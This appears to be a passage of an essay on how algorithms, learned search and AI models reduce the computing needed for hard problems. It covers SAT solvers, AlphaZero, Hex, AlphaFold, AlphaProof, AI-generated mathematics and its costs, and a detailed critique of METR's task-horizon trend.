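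She also showed how much the choice of problems matters. The formula whose solving time fell from 311 seconds to 0.02 came from a set that a SAT researcher had chosen to illustrate fast progress. In the regular SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, the best times on repeated problems improved much more slowly. Problems that initially took less than a second became about 9% quicker to solve each year, and those that took more than 100 seconds became about 24% quicker. These averages leave out problems that no solver could finish in the earlier competition, so they don't count newly solved problems. AI Impacts cautions that her summary doesn't cover developments after 2013.

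In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks to identify 113 families of algorithms, each containing every exact method for one problem, and searched over 1,137 papers for improvements. Nearly half of the families had barely improved, but 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because somebody replaced an exponential method with one whose running time grew as a fixed power of the problem's size. For example, the obvious way to build an optimal search tree, a structure for looking up stored items, takes exponential time. In 1971, Knuth reduced this to about n³ steps for n items, and two other researchers reduced it to about n log n in the same year.

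Whether algorithms beat hardware depended on the size of the problem:

| Problem size, n | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The same discovery matters more in the lower rows because the advantage of a method whose number of steps grows more slowly increases with n. Replacing n² steps with n log n reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 100 when n is a thousand and about 50,000 when n is a million.

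Sherry and Thompson found that progress within a family came in large, infrequent jumps, whereas Grace found fairly smooth curves. Both can be true, because an average over many problems can rise smoothly even when each problem improves suddenly. Koch and colleagues saw this pattern in integer programming, where a new algorithm typically makes an unsolvable problem solvable, and solving it then gets steadily faster. They also warned that each new idea was helping a smaller share of problems. Sherry and Thompson likewise found that 34% of known families improved during the 1970s and that the share fell afterward, although some of the later families may already have had the best possible method.

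Their survey counts an improvement only if it lowers the growth rate of the worst-case cost. Clause learning let Knuth's solvers solve 98 formulas instead of 4, but it left the worst case of SAT exponential, so the survey might not count it as an improvement.

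## Learned guidance: games, proteins and mathematical proof

People invented clause learning and cutting planes, the rules that let exact solvers skip most of a search. A neural network, a program whose millions of internal numbers are adjusted during training, can learn from examples or practice which parts of a search to skip. It may then need far less computing for each new problem. But training also takes a lot of computing, so this may only move the computing from the search to the training.

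### How a network guides a search

In a game such as Go, the network takes a position as input and gives two outputs. The policy is a probability for each legal move, higher for moves that look promising. The value is an estimate of who will win from that position.

The program uses both to build a tree of future positions. Starting from the current position, it follows moves down the tree, favouring those that have a high probability, have led to good values so far, or have been tried few times. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position, runs the network on it, and uses the resulting value to update the average values of the moves that led there. After repeating this a fixed number of times, it plays the move it has tried most often.

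The policy shrinks the branching factor, and the value limits the depth, so the program doesn't have to play every line to the end of the game. If the policy leaves five serious candidates out of about 250 moves in Go, looking six moves ahead means examining about 16,000 sequences instead of 240 trillion. The search still grows exponentially with depth, but ten times as much computing now adds 1.4 moves of depth instead of 0.4. However, the answer isn't certain to be right, because the search may never examine the best move if the policy gives it a very low probability.

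DeepMind's AlphaGo combined networks of this kind with tree search and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but its successor AlphaZero started from random play and learned only by playing against itself. A search guided by the policy finds better moves than the policy does alone, so AlphaZero trains its network to imitate the search's choices and to predict the game's winner. Each improved network then guides a stronger search.

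DeepMind reported that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, the program it beat. The thousandfold difference overstates the reduction in computation, because AlphaZero did much more computation on each position and had already played millions of practice games.

### Training against search in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex works on a board of any size, so Jones could make the problem harder without changing the game.

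He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had a single artificial neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 versions during training and calculated Elo ratings from about 700 million games between them. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so he set its rating to zero and measured the others against it.

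Training with ten times the computing raised the best rating by about 500 Elo points, until the networks reached perfect play. A player with twice its opponent's computing won about two-thirds of the time. Jones noticed that the same result holds in a much simpler game, where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing and the highest number wins. He treated the match as a coincidence, pending tests of other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that ratings also rise with the logarithm of computing in Connect Four and Pentago. Learned players can therefore have logarithmic returns on the Elo scale too.

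Jones then varied how many positions the trained networks searched before each move on the 9×9 board, from 1 to 512. For each tenfold increase in training, a network could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search. At that rate, about 200 times the training would reduce the search needed from 512 positions to one, the minimum.

This exchange rate makes it possible to work out when extra training pays for itself. Let T be the computing already spent on training and s the computing spent searching for each move. Ten times the training costs an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of s on every move, so it pays for itself after

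9T / (14s/15) ≈ 9.6 × T/s moves

If the original training took as much computing as searching for a million moves, the network would have to play about 9.6 million moves before the savings in search made up for the extra training. The extra training is therefore worthwhile for a network that will play many games, but not for one that will play a single game. Jones had expected search during play to need much less computing than training. He explained that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare for every position that might come up.

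The training compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each extra cell of board width, or by a factor of about 118,000 from 3×3 to 9×9. Over the same range, the number of orders in which players could fill the board rises from about 360,000 to about 6 × 10^120. Training therefore took far less compute than searching the whole space would have, but the compute it needed still grew exponentially with the width of the board.

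Jones played his best networks against MoHex to check how strong they were, but he didn't compare how much computing the two sides used, so the experiment can't show how much computing was saved overall by learning. It also covered only small boards. Jones had wondered whether performance would jump when a network discovered some key idea, but he found smooth curves throughout. He cautioned that this might be specific to Hex.

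### Protein structure as a test

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each link in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes. In 2014, the writer Ramez Naam cited protein folding when he argued that AI systems would not rapidly improve themselves. Gwern quotes him in *Complexity no Bar to AI* as saying that "even some important scenarios of protein folding are exponentially difficult". Naam also pointed out that chemical modelling remained hard even though a dollar bought trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s.

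Six years later, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, a blind contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in backbone position, against 2.8 for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. According to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, nearly two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions were comparable in quality to experimental structures. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the contest, called the result "an astonishing breakthrough" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021).

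AlphaFold 2 relied on evolutionary evidence instead of simulating the physics of folding, which Jumper and colleagues describe as intractable for even moderate-sized proteins. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, so related proteins from many species contain clues about which parts of the chain are close together. *Starting at Go* recounts that researchers had turned to such statistical methods by around 2010, as it became clear that physics alone would not be accurate enough. AlphaFold 2's network takes the sequences of the protein and its relatives as input, produces coordinates for the atoms, and refines them by running its output through the network again.

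Training took about 11 days on 128 specialised processor cores. After that, a single graphics processor could predict the structure of a 384-link protein in about a minute and a 2,500-link protein in about two hours. The longer chain has 6.5 times as many links and took about 115 times as long, so the time grew roughly as the 2.5th power of the length rather than exponentially.

Training AlphaFold 2 required experimental work as well as computing. It learned from the structures of about 100,000 unique proteins, which experimenters had already determined, and each structure had taken months or years. At six months each, that comes to 50,000 years of work. AlphaZero could produce its own practice games, but computing alone could not have produced these measurements.

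The system still had limits. Its accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, and it was much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other chains. It also predicts the final shape without showing how the protein folds into it. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* adds that the general folding problem is still NP-hard in standard formal models. Living things use only a special subset of possible chains, those that evolution kept because they fold reliably.

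AlphaFold 2 is therefore consistent with Naam's statement about "some important scenarios", but it is evidence against using worst-case difficulty to predict how hard useful cases will be. Gwern makes the same objection, and adds that accepting an approximate answer can make a problem much easier. For example, by 2007 researchers had found a round trip through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

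### Searching for proofs

A mathematical proof is a sequence of steps, so the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. With ten plausible options at each step, there are 10^20 sequences of 20 steps. The actual number of options is larger, because a step can introduce any new object. For example, one proof that there are infinitely many primes uses the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, which does not appear in the statement of the theorem.

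Checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes each step as a command called a tactic, and a small program called the kernel checks that the resulting proof is valid. A computer can therefore learn from its own attempts without people marking them.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to Lean, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). Its network suggests tactics for what remains to be proved and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search tries these tactics in Lean and explores the promising branches more. When a tactic splits a goal into independent parts, AlphaProof works on each part separately, which can make the search much smaller. With ten options per step, two separate 10-step proofs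 have a total of 2 × 10^10 possible sequences, compared with 10^20 for a single 20-step proof.

The network first learned from code, mathematical text and about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. To give it many more problems to practise on, another model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still learn by proving or disproving the resulting statements. This practice took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU is one of Google's AI processors. The same computing would be enough for about 58 million searches of two TPU-minutes each.

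In exchange, AlphaProof needed much less search on new problems. The final version solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search. In Hex, more search could make up for less training, but AlphaProof with a weak network couldn't find some proofs with any practical amount of search.

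Hubert and colleagues also gave the trained system more computing power for each problem. With the two largest budgets, AlphaProof generated variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on them before trying the original again.

| Computing per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam (undergraduate) problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
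| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the IMO problems, which exclude geometry, each tenfold increase in computing added 4 to 5 percentage points across the whole range, so returns were close to logarithmic. On the Putnam problems, the gain per tenfold increase varied more, from 3 to 11 points. Training greatly improved what AlphaProof could do in two minutes, but further gains still required much more computing.

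The results also varied by subject. With the most compute, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. At the 2024 IMO, it solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including one that only five contestants solved, but neither combinatorics problem. Each solution took two to three days. Together with a geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

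### From known answers to open problems

General-purpose language models have since improved quickly on hard mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of them in one run. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a later model with that name, claims 98%. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI released a revised set in June 2026, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

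Epoch AI also discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set, with their solutions. But a model that misses only about one problem must also have solved almost every problem that OpenAI hadn't seen. Judging by the scores, most of these problems seem to have become solvable between the two models, but the scores don't measure how much computing each answer took.

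In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with claimed results on open problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and selected the results it considered significant. OpenAI said an average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

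Independent checking has so far covered only part of the collection. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain possibly serious errors. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

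A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is new or that the formal statement matches the original question. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but it had only found existing solutions in the literature (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the successes were typical or came from the easiest problems.

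### The price of a solution

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports a test that counts failures as well as successes. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 open conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models could use mathematical software and an offline library of papers, but had no human help.

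GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved a third in the same run, but that attempt didn't count because it cost $405 at Astra's actual prices, over the $300 limit. Further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for one attempt at every conjecture within the limit.

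| Erdős problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |

These results are good evidence that particular problems can suddenly become easier to solve. Erdős posed problem 1 in 1931, and it remained unsolved for 95 years. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Erdős thought the largest number in such a set had to be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, where n is the size of the set. Astra showed that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n.

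However, the problems show no sign of a common rate. Astra solved problem 74 every time, but solved none of 56 other conjectures in 172 attempts. Even on problem 74, one solution cost almost six times as much as another. The average cost per solution was about $10,000 in the fixed-budget run and about $44,000 across all attempts, but most of that money went on failures.

The prices also leave out OpenAI's spending on training, which it can spread over everything the model does. But they include the cost of writing proofs in Lean, which can be much harder than writing them for people. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution whose proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

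Prices from outside the benchmark vary even more. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the computing used to find ten results announced in August 2026 cost about $2,000 in total. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) covers OpenAI's claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Two mathematicians who had been working on it alleged that OpenAI used their data and ideas, then spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies the allegations.

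Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's October release. The rise from 2 to 17 in two months doesn't give a rate of progress, because the later solutions came from different models and methods, often with undisclosed budgets. Nobody knows what the other 51 would cost to solve, and the cost of the first 17 is a poor guide because the cheapest problems tend to be solved first.

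## What the lengthening of AI task horizons measures

METR has estimated a single rate of AI progress across software tasks, which nobody can yet do for open mathematical problems. Its graph shows that the length of task leading AI models can complete has doubled every few months. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

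People often treat three questions about the graph as one. Did task length grow exponentially on METR's tasks? If so, did capability grow exponentially too? And does the trend extend to other kinds of work?

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) assembles 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking the shell script from a list of four file names, takes a person three seconds. A longer one, writing a program that converts data to a new format after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. The longest take up to 30 hours. Each attempt passes or fails an automatic check.

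Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made more than 800 timed attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For 21 tasks without human times, the researchers estimated the length.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times. Its time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. This is not how long the model itself works, since models are usually much faster than people on tasks they can do. To find the horizon, Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve to each model's passes and failures:

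P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7, with logarithms to base 2. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so log h − log t is −2, and

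P(success) = σ(−1.4) = 1 / (1 + e^1.4) ≈ 20%

With this β, each doubling of length roughly halves the odds of success. The model's odds are even at one hour and 1 to 4 at four hours. At 15 minutes they are 4 to 1, an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. An employer who needs reliable results therefore can't hand over every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon.

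### The trend from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. When METR first published its results in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. In a later version of the paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

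In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It did not retest the models from before 2023, but combining their old figures with the new ones gave a doubling time of 196 days, the same as on the old tasks. The doubling time was shorter for recent models, at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new suite as "nearly saturated" and mentions a correction to a modelling error. The correction, dated March, lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with Claude Opus 4.5's falling from 320 minutes to 293. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite's tasks.

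Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. In a note for METR, one of the paper's main authors pointed out that the original estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 had a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But many of the errors affect all models together. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, and the doubling time hardly changes.

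*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger professionals. If METR had, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true growth would be faster than the graph shows.

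On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

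The evidence for roughly exponential growth on METR's tasks is therefore good, although the recent rate is uncertain. The trend can be extrapolated without settling what the horizon measures. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the long-run trend and predicted a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, which is 3.8 doublings short of a month. Models would reach a one-month horizon in early 2028 if it doubled every 196 days, or in spring 2027 if it doubled every four months.

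### Rebuilding the trend from overall scores

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same graph. One critic calculated horizons from each model's overall score, the list of task lengths and a β of 0.7 for every model, ignoring which tasks each model had solved. The horizons still followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Lewis similarly found that each gain of about 6 percentage points in the overall score corresponds to one doubling of the horizon.

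The range of the tasks explains that number. The tasks run from one second to 30 hours, a factor of 108,000, or 16.7 doublings. If they were spread evenly over those doublings, and a model solved everything below its horizon and nothing above it, each doubling of the horizon would add 100/16.7, or 6.0 points, to its score. If scores then rose by the same number of points every year, horizons would double at regular intervals.

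The exponential depends less on how METR chose its tasks than this may suggest, because the horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, which corrects for much of the effect of the task mix. If METR doubled the number of one-second tasks, the scores of all the recent models would rise, while their horizons would stay about the same.

The correction works only if human time predicts which tasks models fail. In the original data, the logarithm of human time explained 83% of the variation in models' average success. When one reader left out the tasks that take less than a minute, the slope was almost the same, but human time explained only 51%. Human time is therefore a useful predictor of which tasks models fail, but a weaker one among tasks of a minute or more, which matter most today.

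The critic also suspected that the S-shaped curve makes the trend almost inevitable, because any model that solves one more task will continue the line. Another reader replied that this depends on when the model solves it. If the next improvement had taken three years, the horizon would have stayed flat until then, whatever curve METR used. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) confirm in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates play no part in fitting the horizons, and accept the exponential growth as an empirical result. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, added that many other curves produce the same trend, including a straight line.

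The small number of tasks is a more serious weakness. The best models of 2025 mostly had horizons between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Many of those tasks were security contests or machine-learning exercises, which AI companies were already training their models to do.

### Human time and difficulty

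Lewis accepts that horizons have grown exponentially but doubts that capability has. He suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty:

time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

If so, each extra unit of difficulty makes a task take people ten times as long, and a model that improves by the same number of units each year, as the invented puzzle solver did, has an exponentially growing horizon. The exponential would then come from how quickly human completion time rises with difficulty, rather than from how quickly AI improves.

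Studies of human testing give this some support. The times people need to answer questions or finish tests typically differ by factors rather than fixed amounts, and a difference in ability roughly multiplies the time. METR's data show a similar pattern. When Kwa and colleagues timed people fixing problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it. Few would say the maintainers were 5 to 18 times more capable, but part of the difference must come from knowing the code, so the comparison doesn't show how time depends on ability alone.

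Lewis's test case is the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, two versions of one model released about three months apart. The horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, this 426-minute gain was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the gain was 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

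Lewis concedes that the example is partly noise. On the 80% horizon, the same step was only about 40% as large as all earlier growth combined. Any quantity that more than doubles also gains more than its previous total. The number of transistors on a chip has done so many times, and nobody finds that absurd, because a transistor count measures only the number of transistors. The example therefore gives no reason to doubt the growth in horizons, but it is evidence against treating the horizon as a direct measure of capability, since hardly anyone who used both versions would say that the step between them exceeded all earlier progress.

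One of the people who built METR's benchmark replied to an argument of this kind that the time a task takes can be expected to grow exponentially with difficulty, because a harder task is often made up of several easier ones. Getting groceries, for example, means driving to the shop, shopping and driving home. If each level of task consists of three tasks from the level below, and the simplest takes a minute, a task five levels up takes 3^5 = 243 minutes.

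This explains how levels and minutes are related, but not which of them measures capability. The same progress is steady when counted in levels and exponential when measured in minutes. The number of parts also varies from task to task, so there is no agreed way to count levels, while minutes can be measured with a clock.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They used the records of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The rise is roughly linear over most of the range, but difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.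 Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

Outside the flat stretch, their result agrees with Lewis's picture, in which each doubling of human time adds a fixed amount of difficulty. But they derive their unit of difficulty from the odds of success, so it has the same limits as the units of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The main reply to Lewis is that users care about working time, which gives minutes a meaning that difficulty levels lack. But doubling the horizon doesn't necessarily double an assistant's usefulness. The same builder of the benchmark pointed out that when the horizon doubles, the user has to step in half as often, but each intervention takes longer because there is more code to read and the mistakes are more complicated. The builder guessed that on tasks much longer than the horizon, each doubling might speed up the work by a factor of only about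 1.2.

If that guess held throughout, ten doublings would multiply the horizon by 1,024 and the speed of work by about 6. Speed would still grow exponentially, but it would double only about every 15 months if the horizon doubled every four months.

### Whether the mix of tasks explains the recent acceleration

The way METR put its tasks together may explain the faster growth since 2024. About a quarter of the tasks, the shortest ones, are single actions that take up to 30 seconds, such as choosing a file. Nearly all the rest come from a separate collection of longer tasks. Lewis argues that the longer tasks separate good models from slightly better ones more sharply, so steady improvement would look like acceleration once models had mastered the short tasks.

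A possible explanation is that a long task resembles a chain of single actions, as in the formula that Sinha and colleagues used. A small gain in accuracy per action would then make a much bigger difference to the chance of finishing the task.

Two observations fit this account. Models' overall scores began to rise faster after passing about 25%, close to where the short tasks run out. And if the data are edited so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed, its horizon falls by about a quarter, even though better results should raise it. METR's curve uses a single slope, β, for all task lengths, so perfect results on the short tasks make the whole curve steeper, and it crosses 50% at a shorter length.

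The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found could have a similar effect. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025. In between, models crossed a range in which tasks 15 times as long were hardly any harder for them, so a modest improvement could have doubled the horizon several times.

Neither effect can account for the whole trend, and neither shows that the acceleration was false. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time and could have caused a real acceleration. When Kwa and colleagues left out the shortest tasks, horizons grew about 20% faster from 2023 to 2025 than over the full period, a result that fits either explanation. The Epoch Capabilities Index also sped up in 2024, but it had a similar influx of reasoning tests, so its agreement with METR's graph is weaker evidence than it seems.

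### Constant failure rates and infinite horizons

METR's curve describes how success falls with length without giving a reason. Toby Ord proposed one, which is that an AI agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of surviving then halves over each period of length H:

P(success) = 2^(−t/H)

This is the formula for a chain of equally reliable steps, with minutes in place of steps. It fits an early observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single one. It also has only one number to fit, since H determines the whole curve. For a model with a one-hour horizon, the two curves compare as follows:

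| Task length | METR's curve, β = 0.7 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

Under Ord's model, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. An AI system would therefore need a 50% horizon of almost three days to complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so real success rates fall more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate implies. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for AI, so models fail hard tasks even when they are short and still pass some easy tasks that are very long.

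In this model, doubling the horizon means halving the failure rate. The trend since 2019 would then be a steady exponential fall in mistakes per hour of work, which is less mysterious than an exponential rise in intelligence.

It also gives a simple way for horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because the horizon is inversely proportional to the failure rate. Suppose an agent makes ten fatal mistakes per thousand hours and its developers cut that number by two every year. The failure rate falls by the same amount each year, but the horizon rises from about 69 hours to 87, 116, 173 and 347, and becomes infinite in the fifth year.

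Kwa and colleagues note that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual work people can, could technically have an infinite horizon. If it succeeded at more than half of tasks at every length, its success curve would never fall to 50%. If a horizon becomes infinite on some date, which is called a finite-time singularity, it must first grow faster than any exponential.

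The argument is valid, but it assumes that an AGI would have no finite horizon on this test. By Lewis's account, the professionals METR timed have a horizon of only about an hour and a half. They failed almost half of their attempts at the longer tasks, often for reasons that had little to do with ability. A system could therefore match them on this test and still have a finite horizon.

An infinite horizon would also matter less than it sounds. If the agent in the example went from two mistakes per thousand hours to none, its horizon would rise from 347 hours to infinity, but its success rate on 40-hour tasks would rise only from 92% to 100%.

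Forecasts are nevertheless very sensitive to this assumption. According to the METR note, one AI Futures Project model of future progress includes a number for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Changing that number alone moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated AI programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating the right value.

### Other kinds of work

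METR's follow-up work on other fields found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that require a model to see the screen. The METR note put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for physically making coffee at about two minutes. If horizons in every field doubled at the same rate, a hundredfold gap would be a delay of a little over two years (6.6 doublings at four months each). But growth rates also differ between fields, and in some fields the time a task takes a human is a poor guide to how well models do on it. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success.

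Kwa and colleagues tested whether the trend is slower on realistic tasks. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks over the same period. Some of the difference probably comes from how people estimated the lengths of the easiest problems.

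These checks all used tasks that a computer can mark. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that such tasks are unrepresentative. To write an automatic check, someone must already know exactly what a solution looks like, and for many important problems nobody does. Developers can also train a model against an automatic check, so AI is likely to be unusually good at the tasks that are easy to test. The essay also questions whether time measures difficulty across different kinds of work. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be strange to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard.

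METR's November update gives the essay's argument some support. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. A single round of such tests can show a weakness in judgement, but not how fast it is shrinking.

Records from inside AI companies come closer to measuring ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks without help:

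| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI performance on real work lags far behind METR's graph and that the gap is growing. The figures clearly support the first claim. Even in October, OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, several months after METR measured horizons of 12 hours or more.

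They give less clear evidence about growth. In October, the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length they could handle at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. Fitting METR's curve to the two figures for each month, using the logarithmic midpoint of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling roughly every five months, not far from the pace on METR's tasks.

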